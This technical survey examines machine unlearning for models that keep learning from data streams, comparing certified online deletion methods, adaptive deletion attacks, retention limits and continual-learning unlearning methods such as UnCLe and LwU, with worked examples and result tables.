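# Machine unlearning for models trained on evolving data streams

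## What did the 2022 survey leave open, and why is deletion harder when a model keeps learning?

Machine unlearning removes chosen training data, and its influence, from a machine-learning model without retraining the model from scratch. It starts with a deletion request, in which someone asks the model's operator to remove specific data. This data is the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retained data. Erasing a record from a model is harder than erasing it from a database because training spreads each record's influence over many numerical parameters. Attackers have extracted private training data from trained models. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and much of the research on unlearning responds to it. Operators also have their own reasons to remove data, such as getting rid of examples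 that an attacker planted to corrupt the model.

Most unlearning methods deal with models that have finished training. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) listed unlearning for models that keep receiving data from a shifting distribution as one of the field's open questions.

### What counts as unlearned

The usual test is the retraining standard: an unlearned model should match the one that the same training algorithm would have produced without the forget set. Training normally involves random choices, such as the order in which the algorithm draws examples, so two runs on the same data can end in different models. The comparison is therefore between two probability distributions over models. Write A for the training algorithm, D for the training data, F for the forget set and U for the unlearning algorithm. Exact unlearning requires, for every set T of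 possible models,

Pr[U(D, F, A(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ T].

Retraining on the retained data satisfies this trivially. Approximate unlearning only comes close to the retrained model, usually through some cheap adjustment of the finished parameters. Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proven limit on the gap. In its common form the limit consists of two small numbers, ε and δ, such that for every T

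Pr[U(D, F, A(D)) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ T] + δ,

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other, so an observer of the model learns little about whether the deleted data was ever in it.

Nguyen and colleagues treat "approximate" and "certified" almost as synonyms. The difference matters for neural networks because many unlearning methods for them come without a proof, so researchers can only test the result. One such test is a membership inference attack, an attempt to determine from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training set.

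### Models that keep learning

Online learning updates a model after each new data point or small batch. Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal (2025), in *Online Learning and Unlearning*, describe it as a game of T rounds. In round t the learner commits to parameters z_t, a loss function f_t then arrives, and the learner incurs the loss f_t(z_t). The standard score is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight:

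Regret = Σ f_t(z_t) − min_z Σ f_t(z).

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the learner's average disadvantage per round shrinks to zero. Some versions of regret compare the learner with the best sequence of models instead of the best single model.

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or distributions while keeping what it learned earlier. A persistent problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model unintentionally loses earlier abilities as it trains on new data. A deletion request complicates the goal because the operator now wants the model to keep everything it learned earlier except what it learned from the forget set.

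Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that produces the data. A spam filter meets it whenever spammers change their wording.

### The survey's open question

The survey's short paragraph on evolving data streams makes several claims, the first about drift detection. Nguyen and colleagues observe that methods for handling drift look for changes in the model's parameters, and that this detection "might be not reliably correct in unlearning settings". Approximate unlearning also changes the parameters, and the result doesn't exactly match what retraining would have produced. A detector could therefore mistake a deletion for drift, or miss drift that a deletion masks. Nguyen and colleagues ran no experiment on this, and their concern is about detectors that monitor parameters, whereas some detectors monitor the model's error rate instead.

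The survey then forecast that streams of deletion requests would attract more attention within a few years. This is a different subject from streams of data, but the survey's vocabulary obscures the change because the term it uses elsewhere, "stream removal", refers to a sequence of requests. These requests may be non-adaptive, meaning they are fixed without regard to the results of earlier deletions, or adaptive, meaning the choice of what to delete next depends on the current unlearned model.

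The survey next suggests that operators might use unlearning to repair an obsolete model by removing old data that contradicts the new. They would first need a "contradiction analysis between old and new data". Age alone doesn't identify which data to remove, because old data can still be valid. For example, plenty of last year's spam still looks like spam.

Finally, Nguyen and colleagues raise the problem of forget sets that contain out-of-distribution data, meaning examples unlike the rest. The effect of deleting such examples on the model's parameters ranges from almost none to very large. When they revised the survey in September 2024, they added sections on large language models and other generative models and kept all these claims.

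### Three settings

Unlearning on a stream can mean three different problems, which the survey's paragraph runs together.

In the mildest case, the training data is fixed and only the deletion requests arrive over time. For example, a hospital trains a model once on its records, and patients then withdraw one after another. *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (2025) addresses this case, treating deletion requests as a continuous stream instead of a single batch. Errors can accumulate from one request to the next, but the model doesn't learn from new data between requests.

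Deletion is harder when the operator keeps updating the model on new data between deletion requests. Hu and colleagues point out that methods designed to run after training do not readily extend to this case. Stewart (2025), in *Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems*, makes the same objection to two earlier certified methods, which both assume a model that "never learns again after deletion".

The data distribution may also change. The operator may then want to remove old data because a person requests it or because the data is out of date, and these reasons may apply to different records. According to *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026), work on unlearning had almost exclusively concerned privacy, safety and removal requests, not adaptation to drift.

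### Why a past update cannot simply be subtracted

In the interleaved case, logging every update and subtracting the relevant one on request fails. We can see why with a model that has a single parameter z, which starts at 0 and moves halfway to each new value. The values are 8, 4 and 2.

| | Start | After 8 | After 4 | After 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z with the 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| z without the 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
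| Gap | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The model ends at 3, and without the 8 it would have ended at 2. The log shows that the 8 moved z by 4. Subtracting that 4 from 3 gives −1, which is further from the correct value of 2 than the original 3 is, and lower than any value in the stream.

Subtracting an earlier point's update fails because later updates depended on that point. After training on the 8, the model did not move when the 4 arrived, but without the 8 it would have moved by 2. Nguyen and colleagues list this dependence among the basic challenges of unlearning, under the name "incrementality of training". Subtraction does work for the most recent point, since no later update depends on it.

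The correct amount to remove is 1, because each of two later updates halved the original step of 4. Hu and colleagues use a general version of this. If every update multiplies the distance between any two models by at most γ, where γ is no greater than 1, then an initial gap of Δ is at most γ^ℓ · Δ after ℓ further updates. Here γ is ½, Δ is 4 and ℓ is 2. For some well-behaved problems γ can be as large as 1, so the gap may not shrink at all. For neural networks, there is generally no such γ.

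Another approach is to track the gap itself. The method in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* maintains a vector for every training point, computed recursively from the difference between the learned model and the retrained one. This amounts to keeping the bottom row of the table up to date for each point. The memory required grows with the number of points, and Stewart considers this infeasible for a long stream.

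The model's final state also depends on the order of the data. The same three values in reverse order (2, 4 and 8) would leave the model at 5.25. So on a stream, "the retained data" does not describe precisely enough what to retrain on. *Form and Function* (Stewart, 2026) defines the target as the state the learner would have reached on the same stream with the deleted data removed and the original order preserved.

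### Why retraining is not a way out

Retraining meets that target by definition and is the usual remedy for a model trained once. On a stream, the computation it requires grows quickly. Suppose a learner performs one update per data point and receives one deletion request for every hundred points. Over a million points, it receives 10,000 requests, and each requires replaying half a million points on average. The operator performs about five billion updates to handle deletions, compared with one million to learn. New data and new requests also arrive during each replay. For large language models, even a single retraining run costs millions of dollars, according to the summary of *LMCleaner*, a 2026 method that removes data during training.

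Saving copies of earlier models shortens the replay. So does splitting the training set into parts, training a separate model on each, and retraining only the model whose part held the deleted data. But both methods need the training data, and many online learners discard each point after using it once. Stewart notes that many online systems can't use the splitting method because it requires keeping the training set in memory.

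Without the old data, retraining is impossible, and there may be no other way to work out the right answer. In the halving model, the stream 0, 8, 2 takes z to 0, then 4, then 3, which is the same final value as the original stream 8, 4, 2. If the 8 is deleted, the correct result is 2 for the original stream and 1 for the other. Someone who has only the model (3) and the deleted value (8) cannot tell which result is right.

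Storing each point's arrival time would fix this case, but other learners need to store more. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study deletion using only the trained model and the forget set. One of their examples is a classifier that stores the leftmost positive point as its threshold. The threshold is 3 whether the positive points lie at 3, 5 and 9 or at 3, 8 and 9. After the point at 3 is deleted, the threshold should move to 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. Choosing between them requires the next positive point, which is someone else's data and which the classifier did not keep after training.

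This observation leads to a lower bound on ε. Suppose k datasets yield the same trained model but require clearly different models after the same deletion. The unlearning algorithm receives identical inputs in all k cases, so a single output distribution must cover k different targets. If the algorithm must also leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete, ε cannot fall much below log k. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, no finite ε holds across all datasets. The result depends on the learner, because an unlearning algorithm could always recover the retained data from a model that stored its whole training set.

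Staged training, in which a model learns from one dataset after another, also makes deletion harder. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. It then applies gradient ascent on the forget set to both models, a common shortcut that raises a model's error on the data to be forgotten. Their predictions diverge exponentially with the number of ascent steps, so they cannot both end up near the same retrained model.

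Experiments on language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters also showed that training order strongly affects unlearning. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on the same four datasets, moved a safety dataset to different positions in the sequence, and then unlearned it. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent cut the average log probability of the learned refusals by 7.9 when the safety data came first, but by only 0.18 when it came last. These findings do not extend to methods that use retained data or prepare for deletion during training, and a solution would have to come from those methods.

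### What a full solution must do

A full solution has to produce a model indistinguishable from one retrained on the same stream, in the same order, without the deleted data. The model must also stay useful, because, as Radić and colleagues remark, an algorithm that returned the same output whatever its inputs would meet the indistinguishability requirement.

Nguyen and colleagues ask for unlearning that is faster than retraining and uses little storage. On an endless stream, neither time nor memory can keep growing with the total amount of data the model has seen. This requirement is in tension with the retraining standard. For the threshold classifier, with n data points drawn from N possible positions, Radić and colleagues show that ordinary training retains about log(N/n) bits of information about the data, while supporting the deletion of up to m points requires on the order of m · log(N/n)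 bits. Deletion therefore requires some memory beyond the ordinary model, and the practical question is how little is enough.

Deletions must stay in force through later learning. Hu and colleagues therefore apply the guarantee to all outputs after a deletion, not only to the model at the moment of deletion. Correct parameters may not be enough, because some training algorithms keep a memory of past updates that affects future ones. In simulations with one such algorithm, Stewart deleted randomly chosen data and corrected only the parameters. This left the model farther from the target state than making no correction did, with a distance of 322 rather than 188, counting both parameters and memory.

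All of this also has to work under drift. Even without drift, deletion can change the best fixed value, against which accuracy is measured. Under squared error, that value is about 4.7 for 8, 4 and 2, but 3 once the 8 is deleted. Hu and colleagues therefore let the comparison model in their regret change after each deletion. On a stream that keeps falling, though, any fixed value soon becomes inaccurate, so the learner has to follow the current distribution while its deletion guarantee still covers data from an old one.

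## Can a model that learns online delete past data with a guarantee?

A model that learns online can delete past data with a guarantee when its losses are convex, sometimes with almost no overhead. The main result concerns online gradient descent, a simple method that takes a step of size η_t against the gradient of each new loss f_t. Hu and colleagues published this result in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, after a preprint in May 2025.

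### The guarantee

Suppose the operator receives k deletion requests, and request i arrives in round τ_i and concerns the point learned in round u_i. Hu and colleagues compare two runs of the same algorithm. One learns from every point and processes the requests. The other meets a blank in place of each point deleted so far and makes no update there, so all other points keep their places in the stream. Write P_i and Q_i for the distributions of everything the two runs output from round τ_i until the next request. For every i, the guarantee requires

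D_α(P_i ‖ Q_i) ≤ ε, where D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx.

D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α, with α > 1. It is zero when P and Q are the same distribution, and a larger α gives more weight to outputs that are much more likely under P than under Q. After the third request, the second run has blanks for all three deleted points, so the guarantee still covers the earlier deletions.

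The guarantee applies only from the deletion request onward, and anyone who saved an earlier model still has it. Hu and colleagues took this idea from "deletion-as-control", which *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) develops.

### Letting the data fade, then adding noise

When a deletion request arrives, the passive method makes its ordinary update and then adds Gaussian noise to every parameter, without trying to undo the deleted point's effect. The noise only has to hide the remaining gap between the parameters learned with the point and those learned without it. Each update multiplies this gap by at most γ, so an initial gap of Δ is at most γ^ℓ · Δ after ℓ further updates.

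Two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance g apart have a Rényi divergence of α · g²/(2σ²). Hu and colleagues state their result as a bound of αε on this divergence, which the learner meets by setting σ = g/√(2ε).

For example, a model might have one parameter z, between 0 and 1, that tracks a stream of values x in the same range. With a loss of ½(z − x)² and a constant step of 0.1, each update moves z a tenth of the way to the newest value. A single point can move z by at most 0.1, and each later update multiplies the gap between z with and without that point by 0.9. With ε = 0.1, deleting a point immediately requires noise of 0.1/√0.2, or about 0.22, which would ruin an estimate that has to lie between 0 and 1. Twenty updates later, the gap is at most 0.012 and the required noise is about 0.027. An observer who knew both possible values of z before the noise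 was added, and thought the two histories equally likely, would then guess the right history at most 59% of the time.

The noise also shrinks by a tenth with each update, but the learner does not need to add more. This is because later updates treat both runs identically, so they cannot make the runs easier to tell apart.

Each further deletion needs more noise, because the learner must spread its allowance of ε over all requests without knowing how many will come. With the settings in the preprint's regret proof, the tenth deletion needs almost ten times the noise it would need on its own.

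### Why the step size matters

Online learners often use steps that shrink over time, because a constant step keeps the model fluctuating with the latest values. With steps of 1/t, the model in the example becomes the average of the stream. Every point then has a weight of 1/t in round t, however old it is. The gap after a deletion is at most 1/t, which is small on a long stream but falls slowly. Cutting it tenfold takes a stream ten times as long, whereas with the constant step it takes 22 updates.

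The 2025 preprint does not account for this difference. For losses whose curvature lies between μ and β, it uses the contraction factor γ = (β/μ − 1)/(β/μ + 1), which is correct for a constant step of 2/(β + μ). But its main regret theorem combines this γ with steps of 1/(μt). For the squared loss, β and μ are both 1, so γ is 0. That is correct for a constant step of 1, because each update then replaces the model with the newest value. With steps of 1/t, the model is the plain average, and the formula prescribes no noise one round after a point arrives, even though the point still has its full share of the average. The preprint's claim that the regret added by a deletion falls exponentially with the time since the point was learned therefore fails for these steps.

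The regret remains logarithmic. If L is the largest possible gradient, the true gap in round τ is at most L/(μτ). With this bound, the preprint's calculation gives an expected increase in regret of about dL²/(4εμτ) from the noise added for one deletion, where d is the number of model parameters. In the example, a deletion in round 1,000 would add about 0.0025 to the regret.

### Repairing the model first

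The active method moves the model towards the minimum of the loss on the retained data before adding noise. It adapts descent-to-delete, an offline method that runs a few steps of gradient descent on the retained data. An offline model starts near the minimum of the total loss, but an online learner may be far from it, so Hu and colleagues first run gradient descent on all the data seen so far, including the point to be deleted, and then on the retained data alone. The number of steps grows with log τ in the first phase and with log k in the second.

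This can reduce the noise, but the learner must store its past losses. The regret bound also assumes that all losses between two requests have the same minimum, and that this minimum lies within 1/τ of the minimum of the total. In the running example, all values between two requests would have to be identical.

Hu and colleagues compare both methods with three alternatives. The table gives orders of growth for T rounds, k deletions and d parameters.

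| Method | Regret, strongly convex | Regret, convex | Computation per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | log T + k² + noise term | √T + k² + noise term | 1 |
| Active | log T + k² + term for the spacing of requests | no bound | log(kτ) |
| Discard the model and restart | k log T | k√T | 1 |
| Differential privacy | dk log^2.5 T | k√(dT log^2.5 T) | log τ |
| Retraining | log T | √T | τ |

A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, while a merely convex one may have flat stretches. On flat stretches γ can be 1, so the passive method must hide the point's entire original effect. Early points then require the most noise, because the learner took larger steps in early rounds. For one request in round 1,000,000, the noise term is 100 times as large if the point arrived in round 100 as it is if the point arrived in round 10,000. The passive regret bound for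 convex losses also requires the sum of the losses to grow at least quadratically with distance from its minimum.

Differential privacy limits the effect of any single record on the outputs. This protects everyone from the start, including people who will never request a deletion, but it multiplies the bound's growth in T by a factor that depends on d.

The advantage over restarting is less certain than it appears in the table. Over a million rounds, log T is about 14, so k² exceeds k log T when there are more than about 14 deletions. The k² term is partly an overestimate, because the proof treats every interval between requests as if it lasted all T rounds. But the noise term also grows faster than k, so the advantage is proven only for streams with few deletions.

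The compute figure for the active method needs a similar correction, because the table counts steps of gradient descent and each step covers all the stored data. A deletion takes about τ log τ single-point gradients, more than the τ needed to replay the stream, unless the sum of the losses has a compact form, as it does for squared losses.

### Requests that react to the model

Hu and colleagues assume that the stream and the deletion requests are fixed in advance. But people may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. In an example from *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021), researchers publish an attack that identifies some people in the training data, and those people then ask to be removed.

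Deletion requests that depend on the published models can break even exact unlearning. SISA, the best-known method that splits the training data, assigns records at random to parts called shards. Suppose someone works out from the published models which records share a shard, and gets every record in the first shard deleted. SISA is left with one empty shard and several full ones. Retraining from scratch would have spread the remaining records over all the shards, so the empty shard shows that the operator didn't do so. The proof that SISA is exact doesn't apply here because it assumes that requests are independent of the random split.

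Gupta and colleagues tested adaptive deletion requests against two variants of SISA on three standard image datasets. Both variants are exact when requests are fixed in advance, but the adaptive requests produced models clearly distinguishable from retrained ones.

One remedy applies differential privacy to the algorithm's random choices instead of to people's data. If the published outputs reveal little about those choices, a deletion guarantee that holds for requests fixed in advance also holds, with somewhat weaker parameters, for requests that depend on earlier outputs. In experiments, less noise than the theorem requires stopped the attacks.

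Neither deterministic methods nor methods that draw all their randomness after the request need this repair. Hu and colleagues' passive learner draws fresh noise for each deletion, but that noise is still in the model when people decide on the next one. Their proof does not cover requests influenced by noise from earlier deletions.

*Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that even perfect retraining can leak deleted data if later deletion requests depended on it. In a bulletin-board example from *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026), someone reads Alice's message and requests its deletion. If it mentioned Bob, they then have Bob's message deleted, and otherwise Charlie's. Alice's message is gone, but which of the other two is missing still reveals whether she mentioned Bob. *Forget Unlearning* concludes that a deletion method must also protect the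 records still in the dataset, so that nobody can base requests on their contents.

### Retraining for deletions but not for new data

On most streams new data far outnumbers deletion requests, so ideally only deletions would trigger heavy computation. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (Ullah and Arora, 2023) achieves this for convex learners that work from running totals, such as sums of gradients. The learner stores these totals, with added noise, in a binary tree. Each leaf holds one data point's contribution, and each higher node holds the sum of the leaves below it. With n data points, each point contributes directly to only about log n nodes.

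To delete a point, the algorithm replaces it with the last point and corrects the affected sums. It then runs a randomized test on each affected noisy total, comparing how likely that total was under the old sum with how likely it is under the corrected one. If the total passes, the algorithm keeps it and everything the learner computed from it. If the total fails, the algorithm draws a new one and retrains from that position. For a dataset trained on once, the result has exactly the distribution that retraining would give, although most deletions trigger no retraining.

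The test's failure rate depends on ρ, a limit on how much one data point can change the probability of any outcome. On a stream with V deletions, the learner retrains at most about ρV times, up to logarithmic factors, however many points arrive. A smaller ρ requires more noise. For smooth convex losses with n data points and d parameters, the expected excess error is of order 1/√n + √d/(nρ). Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a million points, a hundred parameters and ρ = 0.01, both terms are 0.001, so the noise roughly doubles the error bound, and 10,000 deletions lead to at most about 100 retrainings instead of 10,000.

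The guarantee is weaker on a stream because it covers only the model, not the stored tree. A learner that trains once on a complete dataset can shuffle the data first, so moving the last point into a deleted point's place leaves no trace. A learner on a stream processes points as they arrive, so the same move disturbs the stored order, and someone with access to the operator's internal records could notice. Ullah and Arora also have a version whose guarantee covers the stored state, but its insertions take as much computation as its deletions.

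Both versions assume that deletion requests are made without regard to the algorithm and that data is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. The replacement step relies on the second assumption, because on a drifting stream the newest point is a poor substitute for one from last year.

### What the learner has to keep

Ullah and Arora's tree keeps every data point, and *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* needs a vector for each training point. Stewart instead proposes a "memory pair", a learner and an unlearner that share a fixed amount of memory. The memory is a short list of curvature pairs, each recording how far the parameters moved in a recent update and how much the gradient changed as a result. The learner uses this list to estimate the curvature of the loss. To delete a point, the unlearner computes the point's gradient at the current parameters, takes a step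 in the opposite direction to learning and adds noise.

The operator sets a maximum of m deletions and divides a fixed privacy budget among them. A counter tracks the deletions, and the model needs retraining once the budget is used up. A larger m leaves a smaller share of the budget for each deletion, so the noise per deletion grows with √m and the total effect on the regret bound grows with m^1.5.

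Under strong convexity, the rest of the regret bound is logarithmic in T. Stewart calls this the first such result for certified unlearning, but Hu and colleagues' preprint appeared four months earlier. A separate bound for drifting streams adds a term for the total distance the best model moves, but leaves out the deletion noise.

Stewart sets the noise by the largest possible size of the deletion step. But the noise has to hide the distance between the model after deletion and a model that never saw the point, and that distance depends on how well the step reverses the point's lasting effect. The paper's one experiment streams images of handwritten digits into the model and never deletes any, so it does not show whether the noise is sufficient.

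A strict limit on storage does not make a learner forget. In *Online Algorithms with Limited Data Retention*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that must drop each data point within m rounds and may keep only those points between rounds, not even a running average. They treat m as a legal deadline, like the one month that the General Data Protection Regulation allows for honouring an erasure request.

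A simple learner keeps the latest m points and estimates the stream's mean from them, with a squared error of order 1/m. Immorlica and colleagues found that a learner can do far better by choosing which points to keep. A set of m points has 2^m subsets, and one of them will have an average very close to almost any plausible target. The learner keeps the subset whose average matches its estimate from the whole stream so far. For data of a fixed dimension, to match a learner that keeps everything, m needs to grow only logarithmically with the desired precision.

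This learner follows the retention rule exactly, yet its choice of points carries information about data it dropped long ago. Training for accuracy is enough to produce this behaviour, even if nobody designed the learner to evade the rule. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that the law should regulate outcomes as well as storage. Their analysis assumes that the data distribution does not change.

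### When perfect retraining exposes other people

Hu and colleagues, Ullah and Arora, and Stewart all try to match retraining. Cohen and colleagues show that retraining itself can harm people who never asked for a deletion. Suppose an operator publishes the exact median of 23 values: ten zeros, twelve ones and one private value w between 0 and 1. The median is 1. If someone who contributed a 1 has it deleted, 22 values remain. The usual convention is to take the lower of the two middle values, so the new median is w. Publishing it meets the retraining standard but reveals the private value of someone who didn't request the deletion.

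To address the objection that an exact median always reveals somebody's value, Cohen and colleagues constructed a task that an algorithm can perform once with differential privacy. The algorithm must answer one block of a long, fixed list of counting questions about the dataset, and the number of dummy records determines which block. An attacker who owns the dummy records deletes them one at a time, so the retrained algorithm has to answer further blocks. The attacker can then reconstruct almost the entire dataset from the approximate answers. The number of dummy records needed grows with the size of the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

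The theorem shows that a definition of deletion that perfect retraining satisfies cannot rule out such leaks. Because the task is artificial, the theorem does not establish that ordinary models leak this badly. Requiring differential privacy for all the outputs together would prevent the attack, but it severely reduces accuracy on some tasks.

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition they call "undeleted-safe". Let A(D) be the first output on dataset D, and A(D, y_1, …, y_i) the output after the deletion of y_1 to y_i. In the simplest version, there must be a simulator Sim such that

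Sim(A(D), y_1, …, y_k) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y_1), …, A(D, y_1, …, y_k)).

The simulator is given only the first output and the deleted values. If it can reproduce the whole series of outputs, the later ones contain no new information about anyone whose data was not deleted. Stronger versions of this guarantee let an attacker choose deletions in response to earlier outputs.

Exact sums satisfy the definition, but exact medians do not. Anyone who knows the first sum and the deleted values can compute the new sum by subtraction. An operator can also publish a sum with enough noise for differential privacy and then subtract each deleted value, which protects the people who remain without increasing the error. Protecting the deleted values as well would make the error grow at least in proportion to log k.

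The definition does not require the model to forget. An operator who published a median once and ignored every deletion request would satisfy it. The definition therefore has to be used alongside a deletion guarantee. It also covers only deletions from a fixed dataset, so it does not yet describe a learner that takes in new data.

Within those limits, Hu and colleagues' passive method can satisfy both requirements. Each deletion only adds noise to a model that is already public, and the amount of noise depends on public information, so an observer could have added it without the operator's help. The active method is not guaranteed to satisfy both requirements, because it uses the retained data again at every deletion.

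## Can a neural network that learns task after task also forget on request?

If a task has its own neural network, the operator can delete the task exactly by discarding that network. When tasks share weights, several methods can remove the model's ability to perform a deleted task while it continues to learn others, but there is much less evidence that they remove the task's influence. The first certified method for this setting, from 2026, relies on assumptions that ordinary deep networks may not meet.

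### What protects old tasks also protects deleted ones

Continual learning methods limit catastrophic forgetting by preserving what a network has already learned. Replay methods store some old examples and mix them into later training. Other methods penalise changes to important weights or use distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the earlier model's outputs. All of these methods also preserve any information that someone later asks the operator to delete.

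With replay, the operator can drop the deleted examples from the store. But one popular method, DER++, also stores the model's outputs on each example. The outputs saved for other tasks may come from a model that had already learned the deleted task, so training on them can pass on some of that task's influence. Storing no old data avoids this problem, but Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025) point out in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* that most unlearning methods need the forget set, and many need the retained data too.

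The conflict extends to individual weights. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) measured how much each weight mattered for the data to keep and for the data to delete. On all three benchmarks, only 0.06% of the weights mattered mainly for the data to delete, while 59% to 95% of the weights in use mattered for both.

### Why catastrophic forgetting is not deletion

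Leaving a task unprotected from catastrophic forgetting may not be enough to delete it. Adhikari and colleagues tested this approach as a baseline on versions of handwritten-digit recognition with scrambled pixels. After 15 requests to learn or delete a task, the model still classified 97% of the images from deleted tasks correctly.

The same study applied six standard unlearning methods to a model with a replay store, and removed each deleted task's examples from the store. Under five of the methods, accuracy on a deleted task fell but later rose again as the model learned similar tasks. Models retrained without the deleted digit tasks stayed near chance on them, which suggests that the recovery relied on learning that the deletion had not removed.

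An unlearned model's accuracy on deleted data can also be misleading when it is close to a retrained model's. Vahedifar and colleagues deleted individual images from a small network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. A retrained network still classified 69.5% of the deleted images correctly, because it had learned from similar ones. The figure was 74.8% for SalUn, a method that edits only the weights most sensitive to the forget set, and 95.6% for their own method. They then ran an attack that tries to tell, example by example, whether a model was unlearned or retrained. The attack was much more successful against SalUn, scoring 89 compared with 55 against their method, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

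Catastrophic forgetting can make deletion impossible to measure. In another of their experiments, accuracy on every old task fell to 0% when the model had to choose among all classes without knowing which task an image came from. They therefore measured deletion only in the easier setting, where the model is told which task each image comes from.

### One network per task

Liu, Liu and Stone formalised the problem in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022) and proposed a simple solution. As Adhikari and colleagues describe it, the method trains an independent network for each task and discards a task's network when asked to forget that task. The unlearning is exact because no other network contains anything from the deleted task.

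If each task has its own network, the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and the networks cannot learn from one another. The operator also has to isolate a task before training on it, because once two tasks have trained the same weights, there is no separate network to discard.

### Generating the networks instead of storing them

UnCLe, Adhikari and colleagues' method, also uses one network per task but doesn't store the networks. Instead, a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another, generates them when needed. Each task t has an embedding e_t, a list of 32 numbers. The hypernetwork H, with weights φ, turns e_t into the weights of an image classifier, θ_t = H(e_t; φ).

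To learn a new task, UnCLe starts from a random embedding and trains both e_t and φ on the new data. It also keeps a frozen copy φ* of the old hypernetwork and penalises the average of

‖H(e_s; φ*) − H(e_s; φ)‖²

over all earlier tasks s. This protects the old classifiers without any old images, because the frozen copy can regenerate each classifier from its embedding.

Deleting task f uses the same penalty R on the retained tasks and adds a term that destroys one classifier. UnCLe adjusts φ to minimise

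c · (1/n) Σ ‖H(e_f; φ) − z_i‖² + R,

where c sets the strength of deletion and z_1 to z_n are vectors of random noise, with n = 10. The first deletion takes 100 steps and later ones take fewer. As n grows, the first term approaches the squared size of the generated weights plus a constant. The deletion therefore mostly pulls these weights towards zero, and the classifier ends up giving every class the same probability. Replacing the deleted task's embedding with a random one is not enough. On a sequence of five different image datasets, that shortcut left 81% accuracy on the deleted tasks.

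Adhikari and colleagues tested UnCLe on four benchmarks with sequences of 7 to 30 requests. The longest, on Tiny ImageNet, had 18 requests to learn a task and 12 to delete one. Each task had ten classes, so chance accuracy is 10%. "Spill" is the total change in accuracy, in percentage points, on all other tasks after a deletion, averaged over deletions.

| Method | CIFAR-100, retained | CIFAR-100, deleted | Tiny ImageNet, retained | Tiny ImageNet, deleted | Tiny ImageNet, spill |
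|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnCLe | 62.7% | 10.0% | 55.2% | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Separate networks | 63.1% | – | 54.9% | – | – |
| SalUn | 66.6% | 44.9% | 58.4% | 36.0% | 5.1 |
| JiT | 65.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 7.6 |
| BadTeacher | 61.8% | 14.6% | 52.8% | 15.7% | 9.3 |
| GKT | 57.1% | 10.7% | 52.4% | 11.4% | 16.4 |
| SSD | 43.3% | 10.0% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 14.2 |
| SCRUB | 29.5% | 10.1% | 19.5% | 10.0% | 9.5 |

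UnCLe roughly matches separate networks on retained tasks and disturbs those tasks far less than the other methods do. Deletion also frees capacity. On Tiny ImageNet, a version that never deleted anything reached only 50.5% on the same retained tasks.

The evidence of forgetting is weaker. The 10% accuracy on the deleted task is partly a product of tuning, because the team preferred values of c that brought it down to chance. They also report that a membership inference attack on UnCLe scored 50%, no better than guessing. This is little evidence of forgetting, because on the digit tasks the attack scored 49.6% against a model that had only trained further on the retained data and still classified 68% of the deleted images correctly. Adhikari and colleagues note that all the methods score alike on this attack.

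UnCLe's deletion step also preserves, by design, some of the deleted task's influence on later tasks. Tasks learn from one another through a shared hypernetwork, so the deleted task may have shaped the classifiers for the tasks that followed. The penalty R holds those classifiers where they are, whereas retraining without the deleted task would have produced different ones. UnCLe removes the ability to perform a task, but there is no proof that it removes the rest of the task's influence. It also cannot delete a single class or one person's records from within a task.

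### Sorting the weights

Learning with Unlearning, or LwU, keeps a single network of fixed size. When a deletion request arrives, the operator supplies the forget set and a small sample of the retained data. LwU scores every weight twice, once on each set, by the average squared gradient of the loss. A high score means a small change to the weight would change the loss sharply. LwU then scales the scores to make them comparable and sorts the weights into four zones.

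| Weight matters for | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Mainly the retained data | Freeze |
| Mainly the forget set | Reset to random values and release for later tasks |
| Both | Raise the loss on the forget set, with little effect on the retained sample |
| Neither | Leave free for the next task |

For the contested weights, let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the loss on the forget set and on the retained sample. LwU moves these weights along

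g_f − (⟨g_f, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r.

The subtraction removes the part of the step that would change the loss on retained data, but this holds only for small steps and only for the sample supplied. A repair phase then trains the edited network to match the earlier model's outputs on the retained sample, with the deleted classes masked out of those outputs.

Vahedifar and colleagues tested deletion in the middle of a stream by splitting the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two. They deleted one class after the third task, then taught the network the last two tasks. Accuracy on the retained classes ended at 95.9%, compared with 96.3% for retraining. Accuracy on the deleted class was 5.8% after the deletion and 6.9% at the end, compared with 0% for retraining. With two deletions, accuracy on the first deleted class ended at 15%, and results varied widely between runs.

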